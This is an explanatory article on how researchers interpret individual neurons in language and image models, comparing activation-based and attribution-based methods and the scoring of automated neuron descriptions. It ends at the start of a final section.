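# Explaining individual neurons in neural networks: activation-based and attribution-based methods

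## What is a neuron, and what does it mean for it to affect a token?

A neuron in an artificial neural network is a unit that takes in many numbers and outputs one. A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and no one designs what each one does. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how each neuron behaves, until the model predicts text well, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a particular neuron does. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give reasons to study how language models work internally: making them safe and fair, and correcting their biases and errors.

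Explanations of single neurons come in two broad kinds. An activation-based explanation describes the inputs on which the neuron is active. A researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, collects the passages where the neuron's output is high, and looks for what they have in common. An attribution-based explanation describes what the neuron contributes to the model's output, or what made the neuron the way it is. It may draw on the words that the neuron's weights promote, the predictions that change when someone switches the neuron off, or the training text that shaped its weights. The two kinds of explanation often involve different words for the same neuron, partly because of the neuron's arithmetic and partly because "affecting a word" can mean several things.

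### Neurons in a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

For simplicity, we can treat each word in the sentence *She poured milk into her coffee* as one token. At the position of *milk*, the model uses *She poured milk* to assign a probability to every token that might come next, including *into*, *and*, *over* and tens of thousands of others. It makes a similar prediction at every position.

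Most language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The final vector at a position is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the blocks.

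The neurons sit in the MLP. Each has a vector of input weights, w_in, a vector of output weights, w_out, and a single number b, the bias. Its calculation has three steps:

z = w_in · x + b

a = σ(z)

contribution to the residual stream = a · w_out

Here x is the residual stream at one position, after a normalisation step that rescales it. The product w_in · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, so z is large when x points in roughly the same direction as w_in. The function σ is the nonlinearity, and its simplest version, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which is a single number for one position in one text.

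*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example in which a neuron with input weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. For the same input, its weighted sum z is about −3.02, which ReLU turns into 0, so this neuron would add nothing to the residual stream at this position.

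The output of the MLP is the sum of a · w_out over all its neurons. This formula is not specific to text, and *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses it to define neurons in models of protein sequences. Many recent language models leave out the bias and use gated neurons, which have a third weight vector, w_gate. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) write the activation of one common type as Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x), where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. This activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts a multiple of w_out from the residual stream.

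The nonlinearity is also the reason to study neurons individually. Ferrando and colleagues consider a network without one, which multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. Applying any rotation O to the middle layer and undoing it in the next step would leave the output unchanged, since x W₁ O O⁻¹ W₂ = x W₁ W₂. There would therefore be no reason to study one set of axes in that layer over another. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately breaks this symmetry, which makes it more likely, though far from certain, that a single neuron has a meaning on its own.

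### From a neuron to a prediction

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual vector by the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector u_t for every token t in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results to give probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

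Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, apart from a last rescaling. The term that comes directly from one neuron is

a · (w_out · u_t)

Suppose a neuron has activation 2 at *milk*, and w_out · u_t is 0.3 for the token *into*. The neuron then adds 0.6 to the logit of *into*. This multiplies the odds of *into*, relative to a token whose logit the neuron does not change, by e^0.6, about 1.8. Because w_out · u_t contains only weights, a researcher can compute it for the entire vocabulary without running any text. This works because the unembedding can be applied to any vector of the right length. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), an exploration tool for transformers, uses the same property to turn intermediate states of the residual stream into ranked lists of tokens.

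The formula leaves out indirect effects, which arise when the neuron's output changes what later layers compute. Zero ablation includes them. The researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero, runs the rest of the network, and compares the new predictions with the old ones. Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier in which zeroing a single unit associated with snow lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. The method is simple, but setting an activation to zero can put later layers into states that rarely occur in normal use, and this may account for some of the measured change.

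### Three meanings of "affecting a token"

If a neuron is active at *milk* in *She poured milk into her coffee*, any of at least three tokens in the sentence could reasonably be called the one it affects.

One candidate is *milk*, the token at whose position the neuron is active and the one a display of activations would highlight. But the neuron isn't necessarily a "milk neuron", because attention may have carried information about *She poured* to this position before the neuron is computed. The neuron might respond to liquids being poured, and stay at zero in *She bought milk*. It might even respond to the model's unfinished prediction, since Gerstner and Schütze note that other researchers interpret the residual stream as holding an intermediate guess about the next token.

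Another candidate is *into*, the next token, because the neuron changes its probability. An ordinary list of activating passages doesn't mark this word, because it comes after the position where the neuron activates. The neuron may also change the probability of tokens that are not in the sentence, for instance by making *over* less likely. It can also affect predictions later in the text, because attention heads at *her* can use what the neuron added at *milk* and so change the probability of *coffee*.

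The remaining meaning concerns how the neuron came to have its weights. During training, the model receives a loss at each position, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual next token. The training algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the model had encountered our sentence in training and had given *coffee* too low a probability. That prediction depended in part on what attention carried forward from *milk*, and therefore on the neuron. In plain gradient descent, the loss on *coffee* changes the neuron's output weights, by way of its activation at *milk*, by

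−η · a · g

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron's contribution. So the error on *coffee* would move the weights of a neuron that was active at *milk* and whose most direct effect was on *into*.

In practice, each training step combines the losses on many tokens, and the final weights are the cumulative result of all the steps. A text that changed a neuron's weights early in training may not activate the neuron at the end. *training process transparency through gradient*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to study this history directly by training three-layer language models and interpreting the changes in their weights.

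### Receptive and projective fields

Neuroscientists faced a version of this problem before transformers existed. The receptive field of a nerve cell is the set of stimuli that make it fire or, more loosely, the stimulus it responds to most strongly. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) calls the study of receptive fields the canonical method for analysing single cells, and lists synthesizing images that maximally activate a unit as one of its counterparts for artificial networks. The best-known results came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded better to oriented bars and edges than to spots of light. It seemed natural to conclude that those cells detect the boundaries of objects.

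In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to estimate the curvature of surfaces from images of simple shaded shapes. Its hidden units, the ones between input and output, developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of the supposed edge and bar detectors. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a cell's function is difficult to deduce from its receptive field alone, and that one should also look at its connections to cells at later stages of processing, which they called its projective field.

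The term already appears in course notes from the year before. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, describe a network with 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units, trained on 2,000 images of curved surfaces under varying light. The images contained no sharp boundaries, so the units could not have learned to find them, yet most of the hidden units had oriented receptive fields. These units differed in their output connections. Some discriminated mainly by the direction in which the surface curved most, while others carried information about whether it was convex or concave. A few units with circular receptive fields distinguished the larger from the smaller of the two curvatures at a point. About 20 hidden units were enough for the best performance, and the surplus ones could be removed without changing it.

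The network, a small model, showed that a unit can look like an edge detector, judging by the inputs it responds to, while serving a different purpose in the network. It did not prove that cells in the visual cortex compute curvature, so Sejnowski and Lehky suggested testing real cells with curved surfaces. The ideas of receptive and projective fields apply fairly directly to language models. The texts that activate a neuron belong to its receptive field, and the tokens whose probabilities it changes belong to its projective field. Both terms describe a network as it is, regardless of how it was trained.

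*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) still uses this distinction to sort current interpretability methods. It also gives an example from a small classifier of handwritten digits in which the two fields differ. One neuron in the first hidden layer was highly active on images of the digit 3, yet its net contribution to the logit for 3 was small. The 16,384 paths from this neuron through the next two layers had strong positive and strong negative effects that cancelled each other out. The researchers chose the neuron because it showed this pattern, so the example isn't evidence of how common such cancellation is. But it does show that a highly active neuron doesn't necessarily have a large net effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports, from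 both artificial networks and models of the retina, that analysing what hidden units contribute to the output gives a deeper understanding than examining representations alone.

### Neurons with more than one meaning

The imagined neuron has one thing that activates it and one main effect, but many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to, or promote, several unrelated things. Feucht and Bau summarise work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who found both kinds in language models. Some neurons in the middle layers tracked a single property, such as whether the text is Python code. Some in the early layers were active on several different rare word sequences.

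A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this account, which Gerstner and Schütze trace to Elhage and colleagues (2022), the meaningful units of a model are directions in its vector space that need not be perpendicular. The space can hold far more directions if they may overlap a little, and the overlap does limited harm as long as few of the corresponding features are present at once. Each feature is then spread over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several features. Researchers disagree about whether neurons are then the right unit to explain, though Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that small sets of neurons can account for some model behaviours.

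There are four sources of evidence about what a neuron does, whichever unit one prefers. In the example above, the neuron's activations would lead an investigator to *milk*. Its weights show which tokens it would promote directly whenever it is active, including *into*. Measured effects, such as the result of zero ablation, show how much the predictions for this sentence depend on the neuron. Its training history could lead to *coffee*, or to a text that no longer activates the neuron.

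## What do the texts and images that activate a neuron say about it?

Researchers first developed activation-based explanations for image models, where a person can take in an input at a glance, and later applied them to text. Originally, a person looked at the inputs that activated a neuron and named the pattern. Later methods chose the name from a list of labelled concepts, and methods after that used another language model to write it.

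### Inputs that maximise a neuron

Displaying a unit's input weights as a picture works well for the first layer of an image network. It doesn't work for deeper layers, whose weights refer to other units and not to pixels. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed searching for the image that activates a unit most:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

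Here h is the unit's activation, θ is the network's weights, which stay fixed, and ρ is a fixed length for the input vector. Without this limit, scaling up an image could raise the activation indefinitely. This method is called activation maximisation. For a first-layer unit, the solution points in the same direction as w_in, so the method reproduces the familiar picture of the weights. Deeper units have no such formula, so the method starts from random pixels, computes how a small change in each pixel would change the activation, and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it. It repeats this until the activation hardly increases.

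Erhan and colleagues tried this on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random starting points, and most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could have had many peaks. Each unit's pattern also mostly activated that unit and few others. But an optimised image may not resemble anything in the data, and the researchers let pixel values fall outside their normal range because restricting them gave worse results.

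They also considered a simpler option: running existing images through the network and keeping the ones with the highest activation. They objected that someone has to decide how many examples to keep, work out what those examples have in common, and guess which part of each one matters. These objections still apply. Later studies often combined the two methods. Feucht and Bau describe how Gabriel Goh and colleagues used both to identify a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In language models, top-activating examples became the usual starting point because tokens are discrete, so a search can't turn *milk* into *wine* through small steps.

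### Matching units to labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced human judgement with a measurement, scoring units in image networks against a large set of labelled visual concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. Each unit is a filter applied at every location in an image, so its activations form a map.

A later version of the method, which Feucht and Bau summarise, begins by finding the level that a unit's activation exceeds at only 1 per cent of locations. The regions above that level are the ones to which the unit responds strongly. A separate segmentation model marks the regions that contain a dog, a train or another concept. The match between the two is their intersection over union, or IoU:

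IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one region

If the unit's regions cover 200 pixels, the dogs cover 300, and 100 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25. The unit is named after the concept with the highest IoU. Even good matches score far below 1. Examples on Bau and colleagues' project page include a train unit at 0.293, a dog unit at 0.216 and a house unit at 0.142. The scores are low partly because the top 1 per cent of locations needn't cover the same area as, say, the trains in the dataset.

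The method gives the same answer whoever runs it, but it can only find concepts that are on the list, so it can miss things the model has learned that nobody labeled. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) make this criticism of early approaches in general in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can describe a pattern in its own words, without a list. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first ran 50,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, took the 20 with the highest activations as material for the explanation (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). GPT-4 received a few of these at a time, five excerpts of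 64 tokens each according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The prompt listed each token next to its activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

To test the explanation, the researchers gave it to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, together with text for which it could not see the real activations. The simulator predicted the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. More precisely, as Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, the prediction is the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the simulator gives to each. The explanation's score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a:

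r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

The bars denote averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose a neuron has the following activations on the first five tokens of *She poured milk into her coffee*, and two candidate explanations lead to different predictions.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "liquids being poured" | Predicted from "verbs" |
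|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| poured | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| milk | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| into | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| her | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column averages 2, so the real activations deviate from their average by −2, 0, 6, −2 and −2, and the first set of predictions by −2, 3, 3, −2 and −2. The products of these deviations add up to 30. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the activations and 30 for the predictions, so r = 30 ÷ √(48 · 30) ≈ 0.79. For "verbs", the products are 4, 0, −12, 4 and 4, which add up to 0, so the score is 0. Correlation does not depend on the overall scale, so predicting 1 instead of 5 for both *poured* and *milk* would also give 0.79.

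Real scores were mostly much lower. In a summary published under the same title, OpenAI reports explanations scoring at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or roughly one in 300. Most of these neurons were not very interesting. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. Scores fell in deeper layers and, according to Atkinson and Feucht, dropped sharply when Bills and colleagues explained larger models. A high score also did not guarantee that an explanation was correct, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

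Some of the shortfall came from the explainer. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's, and scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Some probably also came from the neurons themselves, because one short sentence can't describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns. Bills and colleagues also searched for combinations of neurons that would be easier to explain. In layer 10, the combinations they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. But the search optimised for this score, so a large improvement is unsurprising.

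### Better descriptions, and more of them

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, applied the approach to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. These neurons are gated and can have strongly negative activations, so the team produced separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative extremes. One neuron's activations were high and positive on phrases such as "east coast" and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

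The largest improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. An explainer model received 10 to 20 top-activating examples, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A simulator then scored each candidate on 20 further top-activating examples and five random ones. Scores varied widely for one neuron in the last layer, whose examples included a company notice in capitals and passages in Russian and Italian. Of five sample descriptions, one about technical or context-specific words scored 0.04, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and one listing fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

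Simulating so many candidates with a large model would have been expensive, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters as the simulator. They trained the explainer on the best descriptions from an earlier round. The whole database cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers and could revise the descriptions after seeing the simulator's scores. With a different simulator that had no special training, the averages were 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. Because scores depend heavily on the simulator, the difference between 0.61 and the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL doesn't measure how much explanations have improved.

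Other pipelines give each neuron several descriptions. The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster. OpenAI's researchers had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

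To evaluate the descriptions, the researchers generated new texts that fitted them and compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on control texts. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a control text does, so guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions reached 0.85, while the single explanations of Bills and colleagues reached 0.64. But the average over all five was only 0.65. The best of five descriptions taken at random from other neurons also reached 0.65, because five attempts offer more chances of a match. It is therefore fairer to compare 0.85 with this random baseline, and the difference is still substantial.

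Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, add repeated revision. GPT-4o drafts broad explanations and splits them into single conditions, and a clustering step groups related conditions. GPT-4o then revises each group's description up to five times, using the simulator's scores as feedback. Revision raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer they tested in three models, for example from 0.600 to 0.663 in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B. They chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, and these may not be typical of the others.

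*NeuronScope* found about five patterns per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and just over two in the other models. These numbers depend on how finely it divides the examples. Transluce's method described one neuron as responding to certain American cities, often ones with a university. *NeuronScope* split this into three descriptions with related meanings: the token "Rolla", towns known for their institutions, and towns in general.

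Simulation scoring is also used for image models. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing their neurons, uses an image-and-text model as the simulator. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) computes the correlation over a full test set of 10,000 inputs, including those on which the neuron is barely active. MAIA, an earlier system that Atkinson and Feucht describe, can generate or edit an image to test a hypothesis, measure the neuron's activation, and use the result to design the next test.

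### What a simulation score measures

A high score shows that the description contains enough information for the simulator to predict much of the neuron's activation on the scoring texts. Feldhus and Kopf point out that the simulator is itself an opaque model, so it can be hard to tell whether a high score is due to the description or to the simulator's own skill at matching patterns. Scores also depend on the choice of texts, which was the main finding of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026). The paper scored sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained network finds. Average simulation scores were fairly stable, but when the researchers drew a new random sample of activating examples from the same texts, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would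 predict, or less. They did not test neurons, but the scoring procedure is the same, which is a reason to trust averages over many neurons more than any single neuron's score.

Even a perfectly reliable score would not show how the activation affects the model's output. In the five-token example, the score is calculated only from the real and predicted activations. If all of the neuron's output weights were set to zero, the neuron would have no effect on the model, but "liquids being poured" would still score 0.79. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help the model count sentences, and the same explanation would predict its activations equally well either way.

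Bills and colleagues did use a second test that involves the model's output. In ablation scoring, they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) ÷ D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average distance between the altered and the normal predictions. D(mean) is the same distance when the neuron's average activation replaces the real values. This test gives more weight to errors that have a larger effect on the model's predictions. The researchers found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for it and took much less compute. However, if a simulator predicted every activation correctly from the description "full stops", it would get a perfect ablation score even though the description doesn't mention capital letters or counting.

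The instructions for writing explanations also favour the input side. The prompt in *NeuronScope* forbids descriptions that depend on words after the activating token. This is correct for predicting activations, but it excludes *into* from any explanation of our neuron. According to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), explanations of a neuron's effect on the output need different tests.

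Activations are still a good place to start because the method needs only a trained model and a collection of texts, so it works even when nobody has kept the training data or a record of training. It has also become cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

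Explanations based on activating texts are also easy to test, because anyone can write a new sentence and check whether the neuron is active. Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues tested a similar method on artificial functions whose meaning they already knew. Atkinson and Feucht report that it recovered 88 per cent of the correct explanations, though the texts it searched came from the same dataset as the answers, which probably helped.

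Plain-language descriptions of neurons also let people search a model for unexpected behaviour. While using a search tool built on the Transluce database, Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They suggest such cases could help trace a model's errors to their source.

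## How much of a neuron's work do its activations leave unexplained?

Most activation-based explanations start from a small number of inputs on which the neuron is highly active. The neuron is also active, less strongly, on many other inputs, and those activations affect the model's output too. Researchers can capture some of this weaker activity by recording activations at every level and on more kinds of input, but no record of a neuron's activations shows how those activations affect the rest of the network.

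### The share of the effect that top examples cover

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect falls on its most activating inputs. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how the result changed for each image. The impact of unit k on image x is

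I_k(x) = (ΔAcc_k(x) − ΔL_k(x)) ÷ 2

ΔAcc is the change in accuracy on an image. Oikarinen and Weng score it as 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the unit, −1 if it does so only without it, and 0 otherwise, then divide by the number of images that the full network gets right. ΔL is the loss with the unit minus the loss without it, divided by the network's total loss. A positive impact means that the unit helped.

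They then sorted the images by the unit's activation and calculated what they call Top Impact, where β is the fraction of images included, counting from the most activating:

TI_k(β) = Σ |I_k(x)| over the top fraction β ÷ Σ |I_k(x)| over all images

If a unit had an equally large effect on every image, TI(β) would equal β, so the top 10 per cent of images would account for 10 per cent of the effect. The measured averages were higher, but a handful of images still did not account for most of the effect.

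| Most activating images included | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

On average, an image in the top 0.2 per cent had about seven and a half times the effect of an average image. Highly activating inputs matter more, especially in later layers, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. The smallest fractions in the table are similar to those used by existing methods. MILAN, an earlier system for describing image units, uses the top 15 images, which is 0.03 per cent of this dataset, and another system, CLIP-Dissect, uses about 100.

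Bills and colleagues also used very few inputs to explain each neuron in GPT-2 XL, showing GPT-4 five excerpts that strongly activated it. But the percentages for ResNet-50 may not apply to language models. If a neuron's activation is close to zero on most tokens, setting it to zero changes little on those tokens, so more of the neuron's effect will occur on its top examples.

Top Impact also has a weakness. Its formula uses absolute values, so small accidental changes in the loss count as much as useful ones of the same size. A unit that slightly disturbed thousands of predictions, improving some and worsening others, would have a large total effect without any clear purpose.

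### Explaining the whole range of activations

One unit in ResNet-50, number 136, is most active on images of snow and skiing. At lower activations, it responds to dogs and similar animals, and the earlier methods missed this because they described only the top images. Oikarinen and Weng proposed explaining a unit by a weighted sum of concepts instead:

s(x) = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …

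Here s(x) is the predicted activation, P(c | x) is the probability that image x contains concept c, and w is the weight of that concept. The probabilities come from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. A regression finds the weights that best predict the unit's activations on all the training images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A search then adds the most promising concepts one by one, up to ten, and stops when no further concept would raise the correlation by more than 0.02. For the last layers of ResNet-50, the explanations averaged between four and five concepts.

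CLIP-Dissect labeled one unit "lobster", while Network Dissection labeled it "hand". The linear explanation assigned a weight of 2.45 to decapod crustaceans, the group that includes lobsters, and 1.30 to wind instruments. The label "hand" probably came from photographs of people holding these crustaceans or instruments.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations by simulation, comparing predicted with real activations on 10,000 images not used for fitting. The average correlation was 0.38 for linear explanations based on SigLIP and 0.19 for the best earlier method. Part of this advantage came from using related models to write and score the explanations. With a less closely related scoring model, the averages fell to 0.30 and 0.17. *Beyond Top Activations* compared five methods for explaining image neurons in a large study with human raters, and linear explanations came first by a clear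 margin.

Ablation scores, which test the predicted activations inside the network, were much lower. Linear explanations scored 0.07 out of 1, and no earlier method scored more than about 0.02. So even an explanation that covers the whole range of activations recovers only a small part of these units' effect on the output. The low scores might come from flaws in the explanations or the simulator, but Oikarinen and Weng believe that much of the difficulty comes from neurons that have no simple explanation.

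### Different concepts at different levels

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found something similar to unit 136 in language models. Their "neurons" are components of the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next, not MLP neurons. They ran labelled texts, including news articles about world affairs, sport, business and technology, through several models and compared each component's activations across categories. A component's activations for one category usually formed a bell-shaped distribution. For the components most strongly associated with a category, the categories' distributions had different averages and limited overlap.

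One such component in Llama-3.2-3B was associated mainly with technology, but a higher activation didn't simply mean more technology. Articles near the middle of its activation range were about microprocessors. Articles near the top were closer to business, including one about subscription prices for Wi-Fi, and some near the bottom were about marathon runners and elections.

To test whether the ranges matter, the researchers assigned each category the interval

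μ ± 2.5σ

where μ is the component's average activation on texts of that category and σ is the standard deviation. They then tried to make the model fail on one category by setting activations to zero, either whenever they fell in that interval or regardless of their value. In GPT-2, switching off half the components of one layer completely lowered accuracy on the chosen news category by 87 percentage points and on the others by 16. Restricting this to the interval still cost 85 points on the chosen category but only 6 on the others.

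The method was less precise on Llama. Complete masking and interval masking both lowered accuracy on the chosen category by about 93 points, but accuracy on the other categories also fell, by 66 points with complete masking and 48 with interval masking. An interval this wide covers almost 99 per cent of a bell-shaped distribution, so it will often include activations that belong to other categories. Activation level helps to separate the meanings of a polysemantic component, but the activation ranges of many meanings still overlap.

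### Different concepts in different texts

The choice of texts can change an explanation just as much. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each token in a sentence. BERT adds a marker at the start of every sentence, and they treated each of the 768 coordinates of that marker's final-layer vector as a neuron, so these are not MLP neurons either.

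In a collection of Quora questions, the top sentences for coordinate 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described events, such as a stadium plan or an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone who looked at only one of these collections could easily settle on a confident but incomplete explanation.

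To check how general this was, the researchers compiled sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction in the vector space, or sentences chosen at random. Two annotators looked at each set without knowing which sentences were random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for coordinates, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of the random ones. Across the four text collections in the study, each coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average.

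Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences that lie furthest in a given direction come from a different region in each collection. Sentences that are close together in the space tend to have similar meanings, so the furthest ones often share a topic even if the direction itself has no meaning. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

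Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of word-coordinate pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the coordinate's activation rose, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections.

MLP neurons may be less prone to this illusion because each has its own nonlinearity. The coordinates in this study don't, so there is less reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. In the last block of an image transformer, Oikarinen and Weng's explanations had an average correlation of 0.35 with MLP neurons' activations and 0.15 with residual stream coordinates. But MLP neurons can be polysemantic too. A narrow collection of texts may contain only one of the things that activate a neuron, so it makes sense to check an explanation on several collections,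 as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend.

### Errors that a high score can hide

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons on a wider set of examples. The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They interpreted each explanation to mean that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and nothing else.

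This claim can fail in two ways, so each neuron needed two sets of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. For the second, the researchers searched a large collection of text for phrases on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fitted. From the results, they calculated

precision = fitting phrases that activate the neuron ÷ all fitting phrases

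recall = activating phrases that fit the explanation ÷ all activating phrases

Average precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the phrases covered by an explanation did not activate the neuron. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that the explanation covered only half of the phrases that did. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active on *Wednesday* in a sentence about a music class but not on *Thursday* in a sentence about groceries. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

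The explanations were still far better than chance, since explanations paired with random neurons scored zero on a combined measure of precision and recall. The test is also strict because it counts any activation above zero, so an explanation that describes only the strong activations loses recall. But these were the best-rated explanations, and within this group, those with higher simulation scores did not have better precision and recall.

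The way Bills and colleagues sampled texts for scoring helps explain why. They used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score can reveal this only if "2001" appears in the sample. It won't appear because of the top-activating excerpts, which are there for "2000". If a fraction p of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

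1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For p = 0.001, this is about 0.5 per cent. The explanation would therefore escape detection about 99.5 per cent of the time.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that the problem is common. It puts 19 evaluation methods into one framework and applies two sanity checks to their metrics, one for missing concept labels and one for extra labels. Evaluations that use only highly activating inputs failed, as did those that mix them with random inputs. Measures such as AUC, which the PRISM study used to evaluate its descriptions, also failed, so they are not reliable on their own. Better sampling can fix much of this. A test set needs enough examples that fit the explanation, including ones that may not activate the neuron, and examples from the neuron's full range of activations.

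### What the maximum leaves open

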